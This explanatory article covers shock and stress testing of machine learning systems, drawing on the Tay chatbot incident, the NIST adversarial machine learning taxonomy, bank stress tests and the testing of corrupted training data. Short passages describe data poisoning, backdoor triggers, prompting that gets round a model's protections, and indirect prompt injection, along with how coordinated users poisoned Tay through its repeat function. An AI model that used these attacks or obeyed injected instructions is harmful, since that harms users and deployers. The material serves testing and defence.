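# Shock testing machine learning systems against corrupted data, false signals and bots

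## What is a shock test, and what does it show that ordinary testing misses?

In a shock test, developers or auditors introduce a chosen disturbance into the data or signals of a machine learning system and measure how its behaviour changes. The disturbance might be a batch of wrongly labelled records, a faulty sensor, or a crowd of users who have agreed to mislead the system. "Shock testing" is not a settled term, and engineers and researchers also call the work stress testing, robustness evaluation, error injection or red teaming. Its written scenarios and graded levels of severity come from the stress tests that regulators run on banks, and many of its attacks come from academic research on how to fool trained models.

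One early public failure was Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft had tested before releasing it on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Tay imitated the speech of an American teenager. *Chatbot Deployment Considerations for Application-Agnostic Human-Machine Dialogues* (Rivas, Chelsi and colleagues, 2020) reports that every new conversation went into a database and that the model kept training on the additions. Some users worked this out and deliberately sent Tay racist and abusive messages, often through a "repeat after me" function. Tay was soon posting abuse itself. It had written more than 96,000 tweets by the time Microsoft withdrew it, about sixteen hours after launch. On 30 March, Microsoft accidentally put Tay back online while engineers were testing repairs, and it got stuck in a loop of repetitive tweets.

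Microsoft's head of research, Peter Lee, apologised two days after the launch, as Vanian (2016) reported in *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*. In his statement, quoted at length in Ethics Unwrapped's *AI & Trust*, Lee said Microsoft had used filters and run user studies with diverse groups. He added that it had "stress-tested Tay under a variety of conditions" to make talking to Tay a positive experience. Microsoft could also draw on its record with Xiaoice, a similar bot in China that had held some 40 million conversations without major trouble. Lee conceded that the company had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had overlooked this kind of coordinated attack.

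The cause of Tay's failure is less clear than the usual account suggests. A press report in the AI Incident Database attributes many of the worst posts to the repeat function, which would repeat almost anything. Rivas and colleagues say that Tay also absorbed the phrases it repeated. A tester would treat these two faults differently, because a filter on outputs can catch a repeated phrase, but an absorbed phrase changes the answers other users get later.

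### How developers train and test a model

A machine learning model is a formula with many adjustable numbers. During training, an algorithm adjusts those numbers until the formula's outputs come close to the known answers in a collection of examples, such as X-rays with a diagnosis attached. Before training, developers set aside a random part of the collection, and afterwards they test the model on it. This held-out test helps them detect a model that has merely memorised its training examples. The model is then used on new cases, which have no answers attached.

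In notation, let the examples (X, Y) come from a distribution P, and let ℓ measure how wrong a prediction f(X) is when the true answer is Y. The model's risk is its average error:

R_P(f) = E_P[ℓ(f(X), Y)]

Training searches for an f with low risk, and the held-out test estimates that risk on data from P. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a held-out score as a kind of contract about average performance on future data from P. If a hospital buys a different scanner, its new images come from a different distribution, and the contract no longer covers them. A distribution shift is a difference like this between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on.

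The score is also only an average. *Thinking Beyond Distributions in Testing Machine Learned Models* (Rostamzadeh, Greer and colleagues, 2021) points out that it gives every example and error the same weight. A system with 99% accuracy can have severe faults in the remaining 1%, and a stop-sign detector's score drops by the same amount whether it misses a sign beside a pedestrian or one on an empty road.

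### Where a shock can enter, and who causes it

A disturbance can reach a system through its training data, through the inputs it receives in use, or through feedback, meaning the clicks, ratings and conversations from which some systems keep learning. Feedback combines the first two routes because inputs received in use later become training data. A disturbance on any of these routes may be an accident or a deliberate attack.

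| Where the shock enters | By accident | On purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Wrong labels, missing values | Data poisoning, including backdoors |
| Inputs in use | A broken sensor, an unfamiliar camera | Adversarial examples, instructions hidden in a web page |
| Feedback | An untypical week of user behaviour | Fake accounts, organised groups of users |

Data poisoning means deliberately altering the data a model learns from. A backdoor is a behaviour planted in this way that appears only when a chosen trigger is present, such as a small patch in the corner of an image. An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a trained model get it wrong.

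A standard reference for the right-hand column is *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in March 2025. It sorts attacks by the type of system, the stage at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Systems that classify or forecast face poisoning during training and "evasion", the use of adversarial examples, once in service. They also face privacy attacks, which extract information about the model or its training data, but these mostly don't change the system's behaviour and so fall outside shock testing. For systems that generate text or images, the main classes are poisoning; direct prompting, in which a user words a request to get around the model's protections; and indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker plants instructions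 in material the model will read.

What a tester should measure depends on the attacker's goal. An availability attack degrades the system for everyone, and ordinary performance figures usually reveal it. An integrity attack forces particular wrong outputs, perhaps in only a few cases, and can leave average performance almost unchanged. The attacker's knowledge also matters, since a white-box attacker knows the training data and the model's design, while a black-box attacker can do little more than send queries. Vassilev and colleagues call the white-box assumption very strong, but justify it as a way to examine the worst case.

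They count Tay as the first example of a real-world poisoning attack and cite two others. Spammers sent millions of emails to mislead Gmail's filter, and somebody submitted near-identical samples of one ransomware family to VirusTotal, a malware-checking service, to make it misclassify that family. All three attacks took place after the system's release and relied on its continual updating.

NIST's taxonomy expressly excludes failures that arise without an adversary, so a team that works through its whole list has still not tested for accidents. A test for one kind of failure can't replace a test for the other, even when the altered records look alike. A tired clerk mislabels records more or less at random, while an attacker who knows the model can calculate which records will do the most damage. Random errors may therefore do little harm at a rate where chosen errors would ruin the model.

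### Why a good held-out score does not settle robustness

A very accurate model may still fail under disturbances. D'Amour and colleagues gave the best-known argument for this in 2020. They call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many different models with about the same held-out performance. Developers cannot use the held-out test to choose between these models, so the one they get depends on an arbitrary detail of the training run.

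Their simplest illustration is an epidemic. In a standard model of infection, the number of cases at first grows at the rate β − 1/D, where β is the rate of transmission and D is the average number of days a person stays infectious. Early data determine only this difference. If the growth rate is 0.2 a day, β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.7 with D = 2 both fit the data, so checking against the early weeks can't distinguish them. But the first pair predicts that about 30% of the population will be infected at the peak, and the second predicts under 5%.

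The same thing happens in large networks. The team trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, that differed only in the random seed, the number that sets the random choices made in training. On ordinary held-out photographs, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of those photographs, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary photographs did not reliably predict its rank on the pixelated ones. Accuracy differed little between copies when the brightness changed, so the divergence depends on the shock. A larger classifier trained on far more data lost much less accuracy, but its copies still diverged, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points when the contrast changed.

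The scatter matters little for pixelated images, since none of the 50 copies was much use on them. The medical result is more troubling. Ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease performed about equally on photographs from familiar cameras. On a camera type absent from training, they varied more in how well they ranked diseased eyes above healthy ones. The new-camera sample was small, with 287 images against 3,712 from familiar cameras, but the team tested whether chance could explain the extra variation and found it unlikely (p = 0.007).

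These results are from 2020 and concern models of that time. Eight months later, *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) reported that models with higher held-out accuracy also did better on shifted data, across many designs, training-set sizes and kinds of shift. The two findings are compatible, though they look opposed, because a trend across good and bad models is little help in choosing among 50 whose accuracy differs by no more than a tenth of a point. The trend was also weaker for some artificial corruptions of images, and artificial corruption is much of what a shock test injects.

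For *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds or thousands of models for each dataset, then searched the data from the new setting for a large subset on which models with higher held-out accuracy did worse. For chest X-rays, held-out accuracy and accuracy on an unseen hospital's data had a correlation of 0.86 over the full set of 71,433 images, but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000. Such a search is bound to find something, so they confirmed the result on models not used in the search and showed that random subsets kept the positive trend. The subsets ranged from about three quarters of the X-rays to 6% of a collection of drawings and photographs. Marzyeh Ghassemi, a member of the team, told MIT EECS, in *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, that the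 best model on average could be the worst for 6 to 75% of new data. That somewhat overstates the result, because a negative correlation is only a tendency across many models, but an average can clearly hide a large group of patients for whom the "better" model is worse.

Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, found that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can be enough to reverse the trend. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* attributes the reassuring trend to the benchmarks, many of which omit the harmful shifts they are supposed to test and so, like the tests of Tay, cover the wrong scenario.

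Recent work still finds variation between seeds. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) estimates how much this variation raises the evidence needed to call one medical-imaging model better than another. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) studies certified robustness, where a proof shows that no alteration below a stated size can change a prediction. Copies that did well because of their seed kept their advantage on a second test set of handwritten digits, with correlations of at least 96.6%, but on images of frost on Mars the correlation fell as low as 31.1%. Developers therefore have to test the exact copy they will deploy, since a result for one copy may not hold for those trained with other seeds.

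### The steps of a shock test

Take an invented case. A hospital uses a model that reads patients' vital signs and scores their risk of deteriorating within a day.

The **scenario** is a written description of what the disturbance changes, where it enters, and who or what causes it. Here, some bedside oxygen sensors freeze and keep reporting their last normal value. For Tay, a scenario might have been "several hundred users agree to teach the bot abuse through its repeat function".

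**Severity** is the size of the disturbance, in this case the share of oxygen readings that are frozen. The hospital picks several levels, from 0% to 40%.

**Injection** is the step where testers introduce the disturbance. To shock inputs, they alter copies of real records and leave the model unchanged. Shocking training data takes more work because they must retrain the model on the altered data. To shock feedback, they must run the whole loop of use and relearning for some time. Because the sensors that freeze are chosen at random, testers repeat each level of disturbance with several random draws.

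A common measure of a model's performance is the AUC, the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUC of 1 is perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance. Suppose two patients who deteriorated had scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three who stayed well had 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. There are six ways to pair a patient who deteriorated with one who stayed well. The model ranks five of these pairs correctly, all except 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. If a frozen sensor cuts the first patient's score from 0.9 to 0.5, that patient also falls below the 0.6, and the AUC drops to 4/6, or 0.67.

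Plotting the score against severity gives a dose-response curve. The figures below, also invented, are for two copies of the hospital's model that differ only in their random seed.

| Share of readings frozen | 0% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC, copy A | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| AUC, copy B | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.60 |

The first column, where the copies are identical, is the ordinary held-out test. An average over all patients may still hide poor results in one group. D'Amour and colleagues describe two finer measurements. A stratified evaluation scores each group, such as each ward, separately. A contrastive evaluation compares the output for the same patient with and without the shock, which here would show how many alarms the frozen sensors silence.

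The **decision** depends on whether the result meets a limit that the hospital set beforehand. If the hospital required an AUC of at least 0.80 with 10% of readings frozen, copy A passes and copy B fails. Copy A's pass is little evidence of how it would perform on a night when 20% of the sensors freeze. Rostamzadeh and colleagues borrow the practice of writing down conditions and pass criteria from software engineering, and urge testers to weigh failures by the harm they do, since a car that misreads a pedestrian makes a worse mistake than one that misreads a can on the road.

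The decision should also rest on data that nobody used to tune the model. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) compares methods for correcting models that rely on misleading cues. It found that the scores used to choose settings consistently overestimated final performance and sometimes pointed to the wrong setting. Each retrained copy of a model also needs its own test. A system like Tay, which retrains on its users' messages, soon differs from the version that was tested, so its developers must either repeat the test on a schedule or stop the learning between tests.

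## What can developers take from bank stress tests?

The invented hospital chose its own pass mark, an AUC of 0.80, and its own worst case, 40% of readings frozen, with no outside input. Bank supervisors have set pass marks and worst cases in public since 2009, for tests that affect how much money a bank can pay its shareholders, and US banks have sued the supervisors over these choices. Some of the supervisors' lessons apply to machine learning systems, though fewer than the shared vocabulary suggests.

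### From a scenario to a capital requirement

A bank's capital is the money its owners have at stake, rather than money it has borrowed from depositors and others. Losses come out of capital first, so a bank with more capital can survive larger losses. Supervisors express capital as a share of the bank's assets, weighted by risk, so a dollar lent on a house usually counts for less than a dollar lent on a credit card.

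In the United States the Federal Reserve, the central bank, tests the largest banks every year. It writes a "severely adverse" scenario, a hypothetical recession described by 28 variables such as unemployment, house prices and interest rates. The Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) sets out the steps that follow. Twenty-one component models combine the scenario with detailed data from each bank, and project its revenue, losses and capital over nine quarters. For most kinds of loan, the projected loss in a quarter is:

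loss = probability of default × loss given default × exposure at default

Exposure at default is the balance owed when the borrower stops paying, and loss given default is the share of that balance the bank never recovers. The Federal Reserve assumes that each bank keeps its lending at the current level throughout the test, so a bank cannot improve its result by turning customers away.

Suppose a bank has $12bn of capital and $140bn of loans, which come to $100bn after weighting for risk, so its capital ratio is 12%. The table combines the nine quarters into one period to keep the arithmetic short.

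| Loans | Exposure | Probability of default | Loss given default | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mortgages | $80bn | 5% | 30% | $1.2bn |
| Commercial property | $40bn | 15% | 40% | $2.4bn |
| Credit cards | $20bn | 20% | 75% | $3.0bn |

The losses add up to $6.6bn. If the bank earns $3.6bn from its ordinary business over the same period, its capital falls by $3.0bn (ignoring tax), and its ratio drops from 12% to 9%.

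Since 2020 that drop has been used to set a requirement called the stress capital buffer. The buffer equals the fall from the starting ratio to the lowest projected one, plus a year of planned dividends as a share of weighted assets, and it can't be less than 2.5%. With $0.5bn of planned dividends, this bank's buffer is 3.0 + 0.5 = 3.5%. The buffer is added to a basic minimum of 4.5%, so the bank needs 8% and has well over that. A bank with the same loans and only $7bn of capital would be $1bn short. The regulator usually makes such a bank rebuild its capital by holding back dividends and share repurchases, as law professor Kathryn Judge explains in a case study for Microsoft, *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*.

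The 40% in the commercial property row is an estimate. If it were 30%, the loss on those loans would be $1.8bn, the buffer would fall to 2.9%, and the bank would need $600m less capital. Banks therefore care a great deal about the details of the models.

### Why the 2009 test was believed

The first US bank stress test was an emergency measure. By the autumn of 2008, large banks could not credibly say how much they stood to lose on mortgages, so investors assumed the worst. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor who worked at the Treasury during the crisis, describes what followed in *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* (2025).

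Supervisors tested 19 institutions against a recession deeper and longer than forecasters expected, with a further steep fall in house prices. They checked the banks' data and modelling assumptions and published a result for each bank. Ten of the 19 needed more capital, $75bn in total, and nine of those raised their share from private sources within the six-month deadline. Bank shares recovered after the results came out in May.

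Judge attributes much of the 2009 test's credibility to money that Congress had already approved. Supervisors are normally reluctant to run a public exercise that might expose a weak bank, because the announcement itself can do damage. In 2009 they could take that risk because the Treasury had $700bn to recapitalise any bank that failed the test and could not raise funds elsewhere. Barr also says the government backstop played a big part in the test's success.

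The recovery is weaker evidence for the test than it seems, because the government was also guaranteeing bank funding and the Federal Reserve was supporting the financial system. Nobody can say how bank shares would have moved without the test. This doesn't affect Judge's point, which is about why supervisors were willing to set a hard test rather than what the test achieved.

Developers face a similar problem. A team that has promised a launch next week, with no earlier model to fall back on, has a strong incentive to choose shocks that its system will survive. If the team has set aside time for retraining, or the hospital has nurses ready to take over the scoring, they can act on a bad result. Developers should make such arrangements before choosing how severe the shocks will be.

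### Severe but plausible

Barr lists the elements that later bank stress tests kept from the 2009 exercise, starting with a "severe but plausible" scenario. A mild scenario reveals little, and a far-fetched one gives managers an excuse to ignore the result.

The Federal Reserve has since set rules for how severe its scenarios must be. It models them on American recessions since the Second World War, and under normal conditions unemployment must peak at 10% or more. This minimum makes the assumed rise in unemployment larger when the economy is doing well. The Federal Reserve does this deliberately because borrowers look safest in good times, and a test based on those times would underestimate how many of them default in a downturn. A hospital whose oxygen sensors have worked perfectly for a year could make the same mistake by testing only for failures it has seen recently.

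For 2026, the Federal Reserve (2026) set a scenario for 32 banks in which unemployment rises by nearly 5.5 percentage points to 10%, house prices fall by about 30% and commercial property prices fall by 39%. Banks with large trading operations also faced a sudden market shock, and those with substantial trading or custodial business had to absorb the default of the counterparty whose failure would lose them the most money.

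In the results published in June, the banks lost more than $708bn under the scenario, but their combined capital ratio fell by only 1.6 percentage points, according to the Federal Reserve (2026). The ratio fell from 12.8% to a low of 11.2%, and every bank stayed above the minimum, according to The Asian Banker's *All 32 US banks pass Fed stress test* (2026). Campbell (2026) noted in *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* that this was the smallest fall since the 2020 reform.

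The Asian Banker attributes the good result to higher interest rates in the scenario, which offset growing credit losses, and not to better loans, so the result may not mean the banks had become safer. When both the banks and the scenario change from one year to the next, readers can't tell from the headline figure how much each change contributed. Developers who write a new scenario for each release will have the same problem. They can avoid it by keeping one old scenario unchanged and running it alongside the new ones.

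People also disagree about what counts as plausible. The Federal Reserve's *Review of Comments and Summary of Changes* (2026) records that one commenter found the proposed scenario and its market shock too severe to be plausible, given current market conditions. Barr had called the same proposal one of the less stressful in the test's history. Both could be right, since Barr was comparing it with earlier scenarios rather than with current markets. The Federal Reserve left the scenario largely unchanged.

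One way to avoid the argument is to use a reverse stress test, which starts from a failure and looks for the smallest shock that would cause it. Regulators took up the method after the financial crisis revealed that many banks had tested themselves against shocks that were far too mild. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards, recommended reverse tests in May 2009, and Britain's Financial Services Authority adopted rules later that year making them compulsory for banks.

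For the invented bank, failure means capital below the 4.5% minimum, or $4.5bn. It starts with $12bn and earns $3.6bn, so it fails once its losses pass $11.1bn, about 1.7 times the losses in the scenario. Its managers can then ask which events might do that, such as a collapse in commercial property together with a wave of card defaults. They still have to judge how likely those events are, but they no longer have to guess in advance how severe a scenario should be. (For a machine learning model, software can do much of this search.)

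### Should the tested see the test?

Until 2020, the Federal Reserve could block the dividend plans of a bank that failed the test. It could object to the bank's figures and, until 2019 in most cases, to the quality of its planning. The stress capital buffer replaced those objections with a formula. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell describes in a post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog how this strengthened an old legal complaint. Critics argued that if a test sets a binding requirement, its models and scenarios are regulations, which US agencies must publish in draft for comment. Banking trade associations sued in December 2024.

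In October 2025 the Federal Reserve's board voted 6 to 1 to propose most of what the banks wanted. Each year it would publish the equations, variables and coefficients of its models. It would also take comments on the scenarios before finalizing them and on any material change to a model. A change counts as material if it moves one bank's projected capital ratio by at least 0.2 percentage points or the average by at least 0.1.

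Michelle Bowman (2025), the board's vice chair for supervision, defended the plan in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*. She argued that secrecy had left banks unable to plan their capital and let requirements drift out of line with real risks, and that public comment would make the models more reliable. Stephen Miran (2025), another governor, added in a statement of the same title that outsiders had never rigorously tested the stress test itself. The invented bank could use its own records to show that it loses 30% on a failed property loan, not 40%, or an academic might show that the true figure was 50%.

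Barr (2025) cast the vote against and set out ten objections in a statement. He expects far more comments like the bank's than like the academic's. Banks have a reason to contest every assumption that raises their capital requirements and to keep quiet about the generous ones, so each round of comments leaves the test a little easier. He also expects banks to buy more of the assets whose risks the models underestimate. If many banks buy the same assets, the test will have helped create a new risk. Banks might also come to rely on the Federal Reserve's models and neglect their own, which he calls a "model monoculture". And the board can't undo publication if it proves a mistake.

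Two episodes support Barr. He recalled in his speech that before the financial crisis, supervisors' tests of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac became formulaic and missed the growing danger. In the late 2010s, some banks bought short-term insurance against a deep recession of the kind the test assumed. The insurance was cheap because investors thought such a recession very unlikely, and it cut some banks' projected losses by billions of dollars. But it offered little protection, because renewing it in a real downturn would have been prohibitively expensive.

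However, the insurance episode supports both sides of the argument over disclosure. Banks gamed the test without seeing the full models, because they only needed to know that it would include a deep recession. Supervisors eventually dealt with the problem by looking at what the banks were doing, and they can still do that after the models are published. It is unclear how much more gaming full disclosure would cause. Barr complains that the proposal contains an admission that there will be some, but no attempt to measure it.

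The changes to the models are also disputed. Barr calculates that the new credit, market and operational risk models would have raised projected capital ratios by about one percentage point in the 2024 or 2025 test, which is worth around $115bn. The CLS Blue Sky Blog reports that the Federal Reserve's estimate for the whole package is 0.29 points, because a new revenue model partly offsets this increase. Barr doubts that the offset will last, since the revenue model relies partly on the banks' own estimates of income and expenses.

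The Federal Reserve answered the charge that scenarios would become predictable by pointing to its guides for setting the variables, most of which leave a range to choose from. It expected the scenarios to be about as harsh as before on average. The first round of comments offers some support to both sides. Only five comments arrived on the 2026 scenarios, which is little outside scrutiny. But one commenter tried to reproduce several of the projected economic paths from the published documentation and failed, a check that outsiders could not have made if the documentation were secret.

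The board adopted the final rules on 30 September 2026, again by 6 to 1, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*. The rules stay close to the proposals, according to 鲍 (Bao) in *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, a report for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. Banks with large trading books will face two versions of the market shock each year, and the one that causes the larger loss will count. That should make it harder for banks to prepare for one particular shock. From 2028 the buffer will be based on the average of two years' results, which the Federal Reserve expects to halve the yearly swings in requirements. It has frozen the existing buffers until 2027, so the 2026 results did not change any bank's requirement.

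Barr would have preferred to cut the link between stress tests and capital requirements. Fixed rules would set the requirements instead, high enough to make up the difference. Supervisors could then keep their models private and try several scenarios a year. He admits that the requirements would fit each bank less closely.

A developer who knows the exact test can prepare for that test alone, as the banks did with their insurance. The hospital's supplier could train its model to recognise records with frozen oxygen readings, and the model might still fail when a sensor drifts slowly. Software testers, unlike the Federal Reserve, can publish the scenario, the levels of severity and the scoring rule but withhold the altered records, because a computer can produce a fresh set for every test. This protects against memorised answers, but not against a model built to handle only frozen sensors.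 To detect such a model, testers also need some scenarios that the supplier has not seen.

### Where the analogy holds, and where it breaks

Developers can borrow the written scenario from bank stress tests, along with the practice of deciding the consequences before the results arrive. They also have an advantage over bank supervisors because they can test the system itself. The Federal Reserve can't put a real bank through a recession, so it has to calculate the losses with models, and the answer is only as good as those models. The hospital can feed frozen readings into a copy of its actual system and watch the scores change. It still has to assume that its artificial faults resemble real ones, but it doesn't need a second model to predict how the first will behave.

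Capital has no real equivalent in most AI systems. It gives banks a common unit, so supervisors can add losses on mortgages to losses on credit cards and compare the result with a legal minimum. A drop in AUC from 0.88 to 0.79 can't be added to a count of abusive posts, and there is no common unit for judging which is worse. Systems that approve loans or block fraud come closest, because their mistakes can be measured in money. A hospital could count missed emergencies, but it would have to decide for itself how many false alarms to accept to avoid missing one emergency.

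Capital also protects a bank against losses that nobody foresaw. If the scenario features a property crash and the bank then loses $3bn to a rogue trader, the same $12bn absorbs the loss. A model's margin on a test doesn't give this general protection. Copy A of the hospital's model cleared its pass mark by 0.06, but that margin doesn't help if somebody mislabels the training records. For general protection the hospital needs a backup outside the model, such as a nurse who checks the patient or a simpler scoring method that staff can switch to. A shock test can show how much backup the hospital needs.

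Banks supply the data for the Federal Reserve's stress tests, but the Fed runs its own models and treats independence from the banks' projections as a design principle. Large banks must also run their own tests, which help supervisors judge how well a bank understands its risks. A developer who chooses the shock, runs the test and sets the limit has done only the equivalent of a bank's own test.

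Microsoft's *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing*, which draws on case studies from eight fields, groups bank stress testing with cybersecurity. It says that testing in both fields may serve more to produce useful information about risk than to trigger enforcement. That description is closer to the test Barr wants than to the one the United States has had since 2020, in which a bank's result feeds directly into its capital requirement. Microsoft also warns that no analogy fits AI perfectly, and finds genome editing and nanoscience instructive because their risks, like AI's, depend heavily on how they are used. A limit of 0.80 that suits one ward may therefore be reckless in another.

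Bank stress tests and shock tests of machine learning systems both tend to examine one institution at a time. The Federal Reserve's test leaves out the contagion that would follow if several large banks got into trouble at once, and Barr argues that cautious assumptions elsewhere in the test have to make up for this. If fifty hospitals buy the same model, a fault in it reaches all of them in the same week, and any plan to borrow staff from a neighbouring hospital fails because that hospital has the same problem. A test at one hospital would miss this unless the scenario included its neighbours.

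The analogy is weakest for deliberate attacks. Recessions aren't designed to exploit a bank's weakest loans, so past recessions are a fair guide to the next one, and a supervisor can reasonably ask how often one so severe occurs. An attacker can probe a model, find an input that makes it fail and reuse it, so a rare failure may become routine. The users who taught Tay to post abuse did roughly this once they had found its repeat function.

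Publishing a test is also riskier when someone may attack the system. Banks may tune themselves to a published test, but attackers can use a list of AI test scenarios to see what the developer has prepared for and infer what it may not have. Developers can model tests for faulty sensors fairly closely on bank stress tests, basing the severity on past failures and adding a margin. To test against deliberate attacks, they need someone to play the attacker and change the attack when the first attempt fails.

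## How is a system tested against errors in its training records?

Most errors in training records are unintentional. A clerk leaves a field blank, two databases fail to match up, or a lender has no repayment history for the people it turned away. A model trained on such records can learn something false, and testing on held-out records often won't reveal this, because those records usually contain the same errors. Testers therefore start with records they have reason to trust, damage a copy, retrain the model on it, and score the model on clean data. Choosing the damage is the hard part, because loan records can be wrong in far more ways than anyone could test, and most of those errors do little harm.

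### Kinds of error

*A Catalog of Data Errors* (Bhadauria, Harmouch and colleagues, 2026) lists 35 types of error in database tables, sorted into missing, incorrect and redundant data. Some missing values are disguised. If a form doesn't allow blanks, someone may type "Unknown" or −99 for an age, and a program may later average the −99 with real ages. The catalogue also includes warning signs that may not be errors, such as an extreme salary, which could be a typing mistake or the correct figure.

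Shock tests of training data mostly use missing values, wrong labels and selection bias. A label is the answer the model is supposed to learn, such as whether a borrower repaid. Selection bias means that whole records are missing and the rest no longer represent the population. *Stress-Testing ML Pipelines with Adversarial Data Corruption* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a computer fault in a gynaecology ward that drops some female patients from a hospital's data.

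Since a 1976 paper by Donald Rubin, statisticians have classified missing values by what the gaps depend on. *MechDetect* (Jung, Chandler and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a table of heroes and the number of quests each has completed. If the gaps in the quest column could fall anywhere, the values are "missing completely at random". If the values are missing for heroes whose names begin with P, the gaps depend on another column and the values are called "missing at random", a confusing term because the gaps aren't random in the everyday sense. If the values are missing whenever a hero has completed more than five quests, they are "missing not at random". These gaps are the hardest to fill because they depend on the missing numbers themselves.

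Wrong labels vary in the same way. Every label may be equally likely to be wrong, or the chance of error may depend on the true answer. It may also depend on the individual record, since a blurred photograph is easier to mislabel than a sharp one.

### Why it matters which records are wrong

Suppose a bank has records of 1,000 past loans, 200 to self-employed borrowers and 800 to salaried ones. The table shows the default rates a model would learn from these records, first intact and then with four kinds of damage.

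| Damage to the records | Self-employed defaults | Salaried defaults |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80 of 200 (40%) | 80 of 800 (10%) |
| 300 outcomes lost at random | about 56 of 140 (40%) | about 56 of 560 (10%) |
| 60 outcomes lost, all self-employed defaults | 20 of 140 (14%) | 80 of 800 (10%) |
| 60 outcomes reversed at random | about 82 of 200 (41%) | about 118 of 800 (15%) |
| 60 self-employed defaults entered as repaid | 20 of 200 (10%) | 80 of 800 (10%) |

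Losing 300 outcomes at random leaves the bank with less data but both rates roughly unchanged. But losing just 60, all from self-employed borrowers who defaulted, cuts that group's apparent default rate from 40% to 14%. This might happen if the bank passed its worst self-employed cases to a debt collector and never got the files back. If the 60 loans were missing from the records entirely, the apparent rate would be the same, but the error would be selection bias.

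Wrong labels do even more damage. If 60 outcomes are reversed at random, self-employed borrowers still look much riskier than salaried ones. But if a clerk enters 60 self-employed defaults as repaid, both groups show a default rate of 10%, and a model trained on the file will treat self-employment as irrelevant. That model would score well on a held-out test drawn from the same file.

Some experimental evidence suggests that the pattern of label errors matters as well as their number. In *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026) damaged images and census records in known ways and had a pool of classifiers label the damaged versions. For instance, lowering the contrast in a photograph of a dog made it look like a black cat. They used these labels to test Co-Teaching and DivideMix, two popular methods for learning from unreliable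 labels. Both methods failed in ways they did not when fallible raters produced a comparable share of wrong labels.

How often real errors depend on the record is harder to establish. Zhu and colleagues examined 398 public census tables with more than 1,100 columns containing gaps, and trained a model to predict from the other columns where each gap would fall. They measured its success by F1, which combines two quantities. Precision is the share of the cases a model flags that are real, and recall is the share of real cases that it flags:

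F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If the bank's model flags 100 loans as likely defaults and 80 of them default, its precision is 0.8. If 160 loans default in all, its recall is 0.5 and its F1 is 0.62. In the census tables, F1 was above 0.9 for 91% of the columns, which Zhu and colleagues take to mean that missing values are mostly systematic.

That probably overstates how many *errors* are systematic. A census may leave the occupation column blank for young children by design, which makes the gap predictable but not a mistake. And where 90% of a column is blank, guessing "blank" for every row gives an F1 of 0.95. Still, a tester who only scatters gaps at random is probably testing a pattern of gaps that these tables seldom contain.

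### What automatic checks catch

Many companies run automatic checks on each new batch of data before using it. TensorFlow Data Validation, a widely used tool, builds a statistical summary of earlier data, called a schema, and alerts users when a new batch doesn't match it. *Data Collection and Quality Challenges in Deep Learning* (2021) explains that a person then decides whether to fix the data or update the schema. Amazon's Deequ similarly examines a sample of data and suggests rules, such as that a column must be at least 99% filled or that its values must lie within a certain range.

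*PrismaDV* (Chen, Phani and Schelter, 2026) describes a fictitious travel company that relies on rules of this kind. One night the rules pass a batch that includes a completed booking without an email address, which crashes the program that emails discounts to customers. The next night they reject a batch because of an unfamiliar country code and a rare guest category, both valid. Staff let the batch through, and the code that trains a model crashes because it divides by the spread of the revenue column, which is zero that night.

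They then measured how common such mistakes are, using 60 programs and 25 damaged batches for each. A batch counted as harmful to a program if it crashed the program or broke an assumption in its code. PrismaDV, their own system, has a language model read the program's code before it writes the rules.

| Checking tool | False alarms on 827 safe cases | Misses among 673 harmful cases |
|---|---|---|
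| Deequ | 693 | 113 |
| TensorFlow Data Validation | 475 | 217 |
| PrismaDV with Gemini 2.5 Flash | 276 | 140 |
| PrismaDV with GPT-5 | 112 | 305 |

Deequ missed the fewest harmful cases, but it raised an alarm on five out of six safe ones, and engineers who get that many false alarms soon stop reading them. Meta designed the alert system described in *Moving Fast With Broken Data* (2023) to keep false alarms rare without manual tuning. PrismaDV with GPT-5 had the opposite weakness to Deequ and missed nearly half the harmful cases. A language model also drafted the 60 programs and their assumptions, so the exact rates may not carry over to a company's own code.

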